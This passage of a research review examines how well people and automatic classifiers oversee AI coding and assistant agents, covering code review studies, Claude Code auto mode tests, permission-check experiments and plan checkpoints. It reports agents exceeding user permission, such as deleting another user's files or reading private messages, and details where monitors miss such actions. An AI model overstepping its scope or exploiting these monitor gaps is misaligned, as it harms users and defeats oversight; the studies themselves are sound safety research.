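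What reviewers are told beforehand also matters. Baum and colleagues asked participants to look for defects and to report anything they were unsure about. Fregnan and colleagues told people only to review as they normally would, and Braz and colleagues did the same with their uninstructed group. That group's detection rates of 3 and 21 percent may be the best available guide to how often a busy reviewer catches a security flaw that nobody has mentioned, though they come from 33 people and two flaws.

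Volunteers who finish a long online experiment are probably more motivated than the average reviewer. Of the 522 people who opened Braz and colleagues' experiment, 150 provided usable reviews. But participants had to judge unfamiliar code and couldn't ask its author about it, and Baum and colleagues' reviewers couldn't open the rest of the program. Higher motivation raises the rates while these restrictions lower them, so the differences between groups within an experiment are better evidence than any single percentage.

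The changes were also small. An agent can produce thousands of lines in an afternoon, and no one in these experiments reviewed that much code. Detection was worse at a few hundred lines than at 31, so there is little reason to expect it to hold up at several thousand.

### Starting from a machine's review

A reviewer with too much code to read can ask another AI system to review it first. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the reviewer. They recruited 29 people who had all worked as professional developers, whereas four of the nine earlier experiments they listed had used only students. The participants reviewed small programs containing 48 planted problems in total, ranging from confusing documentation to serious bugs.

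Participants did some reviews alone. For others, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit. For the rest, they started from a review that described every planted problem correctly. The researchers had written this last kind of review themselves, had GPT-4 rephrase it, and told participants that a machine had produced it.

| | Alone | With GPT-4's review | With a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
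| Median share of planted problems in the final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's unedited reviews covered an average of 42 percent of the planted problems, so reviewers who started from them added very little. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. Reviewers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. The additional problems that GPT-4 reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers gave them an average severity of 1.6 out of 3, against 2.2 for the planted ones.

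GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would find more. The perfect review is a reasonable stand-in for a current model's review, and people who received it reported nearly everything. But they saved no time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Every comment in the perfect review was true, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a false one.

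Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves before they see the machine's comments. If a person alone finds 50 percent of the problems, the machine finds 42 percent, and their misses are independent, together they would find 1 − 0.5 × 0.58, or 71 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a problem that is hard for one to see is often hard for the other, but it could fall a long way and still exceed the 50 percent that people found when they saw the machine's review first. The experiment did not test this arrangement, which would take at least as much time as reviewing alone.

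Seeing someone else's comments doesn't always narrow a reviewer's search. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 people reviewed code, and some of them saw an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the comment did not make people overlook other kinds of bug. It also reminded them to look for a kind they would normally have ignored. One comment covers little of the code, whereas GPT-4's reviews contained about nine comments and may have looked complete.

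Software can also help by showing reviewers evidence and leaving the judgment to them. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hanam and colleagues tested a tool that shows which other parts of a program a change affects. Reviewers who used it worked faster and found more bugs. Only 11 people took part, but the tool addresses the weakness that Baum and colleagues identified, because it brings together code that reviewers would otherwise have to connect from memory.

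### When the reviewer knows that AI wrote the code

Recent experiments have mostly tested the effect of telling people that AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three of them. In the largest, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a short revision labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions. Tang and colleagues found that 28 students repairing AI-written code checked some things more carefully, and did better on some measures, when they knew that AI had written it. Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests labeled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted those labeled as a machine's slightly less often, but they believed that those pull requests came from an older kind of automated repair tool.

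A change in how often people accept code is an improvement only if they reject the faulty code. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two fixes for a security flaw, then chose again after the researchers added authorship labels. AI models had written all the fixes. This design isolates the effect of the labels on people's preferences, but it doesn't measure how often people detect faulty code.

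Reviewers believe that they treat AI-written code differently. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61 percent said they require more evidence before approving it, and project records in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) show about 12 percent more rounds of discussion for AI-written code. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that this caution may not affect reviewers' decisions when they review a particular piece of code.

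Singh and colleagues found that people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, regardless of who was labeled as the author. Among the experiments that Rahman and colleagues compare, this one comes closest to measuring how often reviewers catch errors in AI-written code, although participants judged one short revision at a time, not a whole pull request. An agent can rewrite working code in minutes just to make it easier to check, whereas a human author may resent being asked to. The new version also needs a review, because the rewrite can introduce errors.

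## Experiments on approving single actions

Under action approval, a person sees one step at a time, often as a single line of text, while the agent waits for an answer, whereas a code reviewer judges a finished change. Refusing a step can prevent harm that a final reviewer could only discover afterward. But the pilots in the cockpit studies often let automation take actions that conflicted with their goals. In three experiments from 2026, people also let AI agents take such actions, though at very different rates.

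### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default with auto mode, in which a separate AI model decides whether an action can go ahead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment that compares auto mode with human approval.

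A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

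Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from those figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so they helped least where auto mode failed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

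Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5 percent, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. Habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition, is a likely cause. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts. But *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which concerns human review of agents' code, lists earned trust and workload as other possible reasons that people approve more over time, and both could apply here. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the people who got past 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, differences between testers explain part of the decline.

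Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Anthropic doesn't report checking whether the testers would have recognized the danger if asked to study the command. The 13.6 percent figure therefore doesn't separate people who didn't read the prompt from people who read it and saw nothing wrong. Fewer prompts might help people who have stopped reading, but people who don't understand a command need a clearer prompt.

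The artificial setting probably made human review look worse than it is. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a deleted file in a test environment hurts nobody. They may also have wanted to finish the session and get paid. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, but they had no reason to think it concerned permissions.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in the experiment.

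Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and the same article promotes auto mode as a way to let agents work longer and produce more pull requests. In a blog post about the article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

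### Testing the automatic check on other work

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent needs no approval to read files or to edit those inside the project. A classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward approving an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user for input.

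In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode's classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

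Researchers outside the company found much higher miss rates when they tested that weakness. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that left the target, the scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what was permitted. Some of these were file edits that the classifier never checked, but it also missed 70 percent of the ones it did check. It blocked 32 percent of the permitted actions.

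*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests to test a newer version of Claude Code and two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. The three automatic checks approved between 54 and 93 percent of the out-of-scope actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another user's files, and the check approved the deletion. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent's tools had returned.

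Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating which objects the agent could change, such as only the user's own files in one project. They ran the checks on the same actions again, with and without this sentence.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the rule stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
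| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The checks can give different verdicts on the same action. Claude Code's check approved 13 of its agent's 24 out-of-scope actions during the original runs and 16 of the same 24 in this comparison.

When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with one sentence added to the request to state the rule, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The added sentence therefore prevented actions that the checks had mostly let through. A person who already knows whose files are whose could supply the missing rule at the approval prompt, which is a good argument for asking a person. But neither group of researchers had people judge the same actions, so it's unknown how many they would have stopped.

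Results for Codex differ just as sharply between tests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, reports that Codex's automatic reviewer denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. With this reviewer, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. The two tests used different models, but the unclear requests in Yang and colleagues' test probably explain much of the gap.

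Anthropic also had outside companies test auto mode against deliberate attacks. In a pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission check, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

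Anthropic also found a difference in real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

A check that reads only the text of a command can also miss what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. The project's settings determine what the command removes, so it deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, gives an AI reviewer a short report of the effects, and undoes the command if the reviewer blocks it.

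Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with a destructive effect hidden in a tool, each paired with a harmless task that looked the same. With the report of effects, the reviewer blocked the harmful command in 84 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1 percent of the harmless tasks. Without the report, the same reviewer blocked 62 percent of the harmless tasks. Inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's check with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 63 to 7 percent. Both checks used an OpenAI model, so this compares the two designs and doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

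### What the approval screen shows

People have the same trouble judging a command by its text. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, part of the problem was a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better screen leads to better decisions. In their main example, a user asks an agent to match up supplier invoices and to give an outside auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so only the earlier steps show that the file contains the raw rows.

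The reviewers were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen, and decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

- The conventional screen gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed screen added the exact file, recipient and other settings.
- The log screen added the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order of time.
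- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, but put the user's restriction at the top and joined the relevant steps into one statement. In the invoice example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. It left the person to decide whether that broke the restriction.

| | Conventional | Detailed | Log | Consequence |
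|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional screen, but the median decision took more than twice as long and the workload score was 17 points higher. The conventional and detailed screens also didn't show what the user had forbidden, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of showing that restriction from the benefit of showing the history.

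The extra time is easier to justify when harmful requests are common. If median times are used in place of averages, the log adds about 3 minutes for each additional harmful request it helps people stop when half of all requests are harmful. If only 1 in 100 were harmful and people detected them just as well, it would add about 2 hours and 45 minutes for each one.

The most interesting comparison is between the log and the consequence screen, because both contain the same facts. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence screen may therefore help a lot, make no difference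 or do slight harm.

The interval is wide because only 20 people used each screen, and the difference between the groups was ten decisions, or half a decision per person. A few unusually careful people in one group could produce that difference. If the true reduction is about 8 points, a new study would need roughly 90 people per screen to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance.

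When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the consequence screen or the log. This counts against the idea that organizing facts around consequences makes hidden violations easier to see, because the screen should have helped most in these cases, where a person with a log has the most to piece together. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. There is better evidence that the consequence screen saves time. Decisions took about 5 seconds less with it than with the log, although the interval for that difference runs from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

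Every statement on the consequence screen was correct. In a real product, software would have to work out the consequences, and people might trust a wrong statement. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to work out consequences and tested it separately. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless cases. When the monitor could block actions without asking anyone, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. The monitor had a complete record of every step, which many real tools don't provide.

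### Rules set in advance

A person can also set a rule before the agent starts, such as "never delete anything." Such rules could protect people from habituation, since a rule applies equally to the first action and the fiftieth. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared these rules with approval of every action and with automatic review.

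The 113 participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other 7 went beyond those tasks and included reading the person's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

Thirty-four people approved or refused every action. For another 44, an automatic reviewer allowed some actions and sent the rest to the person. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

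| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the request blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate when asked about an action beyond the request | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than individual approval did, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 32 points. The difference from automatic review was about 14 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups.

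The rules blocked little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 times the assistant went beyond the request in this group, 199 led to a prompt, and people approved 133 of those. "Allow" rules let through another 15, and "never" rules blocked 31. If people had approved prompts at the same 40 percent rate as people who were asked about each action, the standing rules would have blocked about 61 percent of unrequested actions, much the same as individual approval.

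Yan could not determine why people with standing rules approved so much more. This may be partly because the most cautious people chose "never" and so didn't see those prompts, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone with a "never" rule would have refused and everyone with an "allow" rule would have approved, the approval rate across the whole group would be 60 percent, still well above 40 percent. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

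People chose "ask" for some categories because those categories included both necessary and unnecessary actions. A rule against all spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride that the person needed as well as the lounge pass. But reading private information was never necessary in this simulated day, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the person needed. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for this category. The 23 who chose "ask" approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their messages or bank transactions, though they couldn't know in advance that none of these requests would be necessary.

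Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the person wouldn't mind it. Among people asked about every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which they hadn't asked for but may have welcomed. Excluding that call, this group's blocking rate rises from 60 to 68 percent.

The figure for automatic review also depends on human decisions. Yan's reviewer, an AI model, could only allow an action or send it to the person. It sent 10 of the 18 actions, including all 7 that went beyond the request. People then approved those 7 actions 46 percent of the time.

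Claude Code's auto mode instead blocks an action it considers dangerous and lets the agent try something else. Whether a system blocks flagged actions or asks a person about them can matter more than how accurate its check is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the check misses 17 percent of them and flags 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, the rates in Anthropic's tests. If the system blocks what the check flags, 17 harmful actions go ahead. If it asks people, and they approve as often as Yan's participants did, about 55 go ahead, but people would also approve most of the roughly 40 harmless actions that were flagged. The actions in Yan's study were mild, and people might refuse more often if the prompt concerned a production database.

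### Why the human detection rates differ

Human detection rates in these experiments range from 14 to 76 percent.

| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions refused | 14% | 45–76%, depending on the screen | 40–60%, depending on the arrangement |
| Frequency of bad actions | 1 per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Good actions refused | not reported | 8–14% | 6% when people approved every action |
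| Person's task | coding | judging requests | supervising an assistant |

Anthropic's testers may have caught a smaller share of harmful actions than participants in the other studies because such actions were rare in their test and common in the others, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. This effect is large enough, in principle, to explain the difference. In the baggage-screening experiment, making targets rare lowered z(H), the detection rate expressed as a z-score in signal detection theory, by 0.95. The same drop would lower the detection rate on Hossain and colleagues' conventional screen from 45 percent to 14 percent, almost exactly the rate among Anthropic's testers, and the rate in Yan's individual-approval group from 60 percent to 24 percent.

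The match could be a coincidence, and the explanation fits the early refusal rate poorly. Anthropic's testers refused only 17 percent of dangerous commands early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts from which to learn that danger was rare. Rarity within the session can therefore account only for the later decline from 17 to 5 percent. The testers may have already expected danger to be rare because of other work, since Anthropic reports that users approve nearly all permission prompts in ordinary use.

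In Yan's experiment, unrequested actions made up 39 percent of the prompts for people asked to approve every action, and 70 percent for people with automatic review. If a higher share made people more alert, the group with automatic review should have blocked more, but it blocked slightly less. This is weak evidence about rare errors, because unrequested actions were common in both groups.

The person's main task may matter as much as rarity. Anthropic's testers were coding, and the prompts interrupted them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, and Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted. In the flight-simulator study of complacency, people also monitored less well when they had competing tasks.

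The actions also differed. Anthropic chose a clearly dangerous command, which should have been easier to refuse than an invoice file with the wrong contents or a $12 insurance policy. But Anthropic's testers had to understand a command, while Yan described each action in plain language. The participants ranged from professional testers to unpaid volunteers, and none of them could lose their own files or money. Without a false-alarm rate for Anthropic's testers, we can't tell whether they were worse at recognizing danger or just less willing to refuse.

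Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur. Four groups using the same screen and the same harmful requests could separate the two main explanations. Half the people would see a harmful request in every second prompt, and the other half in every fiftieth. Within each half, some would only judge requests, while the others would also have coding to finish. If the people who only judged requests still had a high detection rate when harm was rare, setting aside time for approvals would help more than redesigning the screen.

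## Experiments on checking plans and intermediate stages

A checkpoint covers more of the work than an approval prompt. It could reduce the work the agent has to redo after a mistake, or show the person an error they couldn't see in the finished product. Experiments support the first benefit for slow tasks, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

### Time saved by an earlier check

In the main experiment of *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues tested their scheduling model on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and cooked in the game Overcooked. They did each kind of task twice, once with checkpoints that the model chose and once with a single check at the end. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted an error at the same point in both versions. In shopping, for example,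 the agent failed to replace an item that was out of stock. Participants who noticed a problem clicked back through the steps, marked the first wrong one and waited while the agent redid the rest.

| | Check only at end | Model's checkpoints | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 273 s | 225 s | 17% |
| Image editing | 233 s | 216 s | 7% |
| Overcooked | 314 s | 265 s | 16% |
| All tasks | 265 s | 229 s | 13.54% |

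The time saved depended heavily on where the error was. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early and by 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when it went wrong late. Shopping gained the most, which may be because it had no errors in the middle or because each of its steps took 20 seconds to redo instead of 10.

Most of the time saved was waiting time. The agent's work took up 78 percent of an average run, while the person spent 32 seconds confirming results and 22 seconds looking for the error. Checkpoints cut the time spent looking for the error by 17 percent, or about 4 seconds. Each confirmation was 38 percent shorter, but there were more of them, so confirming took longer in total than with a single check. At least 32 of the 36 seconds saved therefore came from the agent having less to redo. A supervisor who does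 other work while the agent runs would save almost none of their own time with these checkpoints.

The comparison also included only runs with an error, although under the model's assumptions about a third of runs would have none. If the extra checks added 10 seconds to an error-free run, the same schedule would save about 20 seconds on average when a third of runs were error-free, and nothing when 78 percent were.

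Even so, 39 of the 48 participants (81 percent) preferred the checkpoints, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. In the survey, 63 percent agreed that checkpoints reduced the mental burden, and 77 percent disagreed that they interrupted the flow of the task. Several participants said that when the final result was wrong, they had no idea which step to look at. They wanted more checks for important tasks such as planning a trip and fewer for filling a grocery cart. But the model scheduled checks in the shopping task, which people considered trivial, because the shopping agent often made mistakes.

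Zhou and colleagues report neither the number of errors participants missed nor a standard workload score. In the survey, 81 percent agreed that checkpoints reduced errors, but this opinion is not a substitute for a detection rate.

An earlier experiment found no time saving. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, had 18 experienced data analysts answer questions about datasets with three versions of an AI assistant:

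- The stepwise version showed its assumptions and code for one step at a time, and the person could edit both before it continued.
- The phasewise version showed all its assumptions about the data, then a plan for the whole task, then all the code. The person could edit each of the three.
- The conversational version did the whole task at once, and the person asked for changes afterward.

Tasks took about 9 minutes with the conversational version, 10 with the stepwise one and 11 with the phasewise one, differences that could easily be due to chance. There was probably no clear difference because an assistant can rewrite a short program quickly, so a late correction wastes little time. Participants also thought aloud as they worked, which makes the times less reliable.

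### Whether people can judge a plan

Many agents show a plan before they start. A plan takes far less time to read than a trace, and correcting it at that stage wastes no work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested how well people judge such plans and analyzed results from 248 participants recruited online. An assistant built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, did six everyday tasks in a simulation. One group of participants had no control over it, one could edit its plan, one approved or corrected each action, and one did both.

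Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three had flaws. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The trust figures in this table come from the group with no control.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result: no control | Approved actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 89% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
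| Pay a credit card | flawed | 79% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 90% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | correct | 94% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | correct | 87% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Between 79 and 94 percent of people trusted each plan, whether the assistant then succeeded 98 percent of the time or never. Across the two groups that couldn't edit plans, people distrusted an average of 13 percent of both the flawed and the correct plans, so their signal detection sensitivity (their ability to tell the two apart) was close to zero. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so participants had some reason to be more suspicious of them.

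The researchers suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans were clear and logically organized, and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant edited little because the plans "looked fine."

Some of the flaws were also hard to recognize. In the currency task, the plan put the two transactions the user wanted in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule, but someone reading the plan for its meaning would have found both transactions there. The credit card plan also counted as flawed, but it led to the right result 78 percent of the time, so trusting it was reasonable for anyone who cared only about the outcome.

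The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem. The plan was correct and most people trusted it, but the assistant then usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. People who approved each action could correct this choice, and the share of correct results rose from 6 to 23 percent. This was the only one of the six tasks in which taking part in the execution clearly improved the result.

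Editing the plan helped in the currency task, where 10 to 13 percent of the people who could edit it got a correct result and nobody else did. Those who succeeded had split the overloaded step in two. But people also damaged correct plans. In the alarm task, success fell from 95 percent with no control to 75 percent with plan editing. Across all six tasks, average success was 54 percent with no control, 53 percent with action approval, 47 percent with plan editing and 56 percent with both. None of these overall differences was statistically significant.

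That involvement took effort. The researchers had expected the study to take 30 minutes, and they paid people who took part in both stages for an extra 10. Those people also reported a higher workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, where plan editing affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They were less confident too. Lower confidence is useful mainly when the assistant is wrong, and involvement did not make people better at telling right results from wrong ones.

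The currency task also allows a comparison between checking a plan and checking a result, because everyone who couldn't edit the plan got a wrong result. In the group with no control, 11 percent distrusted the plan, but 48 percent distrusted how the assistant carried it out. Among people who approved each action, the figures were 20 and 44 percent. The missing transaction was apparently easier to notice once the assistant had failed to make it. Approving actions didn't help, since a person can't refuse or correct an action that the agent never proposes.

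This is only one error in one task, and people can feel distrust without knowing what is wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an earlier check catches more. An agent's plan may describe the intention adequately but leave out the detail that causes the failure.

### Small steps or whole phases

Designers who want people to check more than the plan must decide how much work to show them at once. Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared two options in their stepwise and phasewise versions. They chose and altered the datasets so that the assistant always got two things wrong without help. For instance, when asked for the top-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalog, it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and misread the ratings. Each participant did two tasks with each version, for 108 tasks in all.

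Participants told the researcher when they thought the answer was correct. If a mistake remained, the researcher pointed it out, and the participant kept working. Participants eventually solved 101 of the 108 tasks, but because they had this help, the success rate is weak evidence of how well they checked. A better measure is how often they declared an answer correct when it still contained a mistake.

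| | Conversational | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks wrongly declared finished | 13 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Tasks never solved | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The first row favors the stepwise version and the second favors the conversational one, but the samples are too small to support either conclusion. If the true rates of premature approval matched the observed 36 percent for the conversational version and 22 percent for the stepwise version, researchers would need roughly 160 tasks per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

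The ratings differed more clearly between versions. People felt more in control with the stepwise and phasewise versions than with the conversational one, and found it easier to check the work and intervene. They also felt more overwhelmed by the amount of information with the phasewise version.

Each arrangement made some errors easier to see. The phasewise version listed the values in each column of the data, so one participant noticed that some Korean dramas had the genre "Unknown" and corrected the assistant's assumptions before it wrote any code. The stepwise version paired a few lines of code with the data they produced, which made mistakes easier to locate. But four participants disliked not knowing what the assistant would do next, and it is hard to judge whether a step is right without knowing what it is for.

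People could also lose their edits to later code if they went back and changed an early assumption, because the assistant then regenerated the code. Some participants therefore avoided changing early steps, even though the correction belonged there. This reluctance makes checkpoints less useful.

Some of the benefit may have come from features other than checkpoints. The stepwise and phasewise versions let people edit the code directly and ask questions about the data in a side panel without disturbing the main task, while the conversational version had neither feature. Participants used the panel's data queries 82 times, mostly to understand the data. Adding the same tools to the conversational version might have made people feel just as much in control.

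One participant felt less need to check the final answer after inspecting every step. Skipping that check saves time but removes a second chance to catch an error.

### Taking part in the work or reviewing it afterward

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, not just review the work better afterward. The paper's system, Pista, is a Microsoft Excel agent that pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. The person sees the formula, the cells involved and an explanation, and can ask a question or request a change. If the requested change affects later steps, Pista creates a second version of the work and keeps the first so the person can compare them.

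Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and one with a plain version of the same agent. The plain version changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarized what it had done. Each task had five parts and was meant to take no more than 15 minutes.

| | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
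| Average length of a request | 13 words | 28 words |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.4 | 2.9 |

People understood the work better with Pista. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they mentioned more of its steps, reasons and formulas, a statistically significant difference. Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the result. Understanding the work matters to someone who later has to defend or update the spreadsheet, even if it doesn't improve the spreadsheet itself.

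The evidence that people catch more errors when they take part is weak. Sabouri and colleagues give no significance test for the number of problems found, and their count includes problems the software pointed out as well as those people noticed themselves. They also don't report how many problems there were to find, so readers can't calculate a detection rate. The nearly equal success rates suggest that finding a few more problems did little to improve the finished work.

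The experiment also doesn't test the claim about review afterward, because no group got better review materials only at the end. The plain agent's users had only the changed spreadsheet and a summary. Pista's users saw the work earlier, but they also saw formulas, explanations and suggested questions. Any of these differences could account for an improvement. Much of that material would work just as well at the end. If one formula fills 500 cells, a person can check the formula instead of the cells, either during the task or afterward. A fair test would include a third group that gets the finished spreadsheet with the same formulas, explanations and editing tools.

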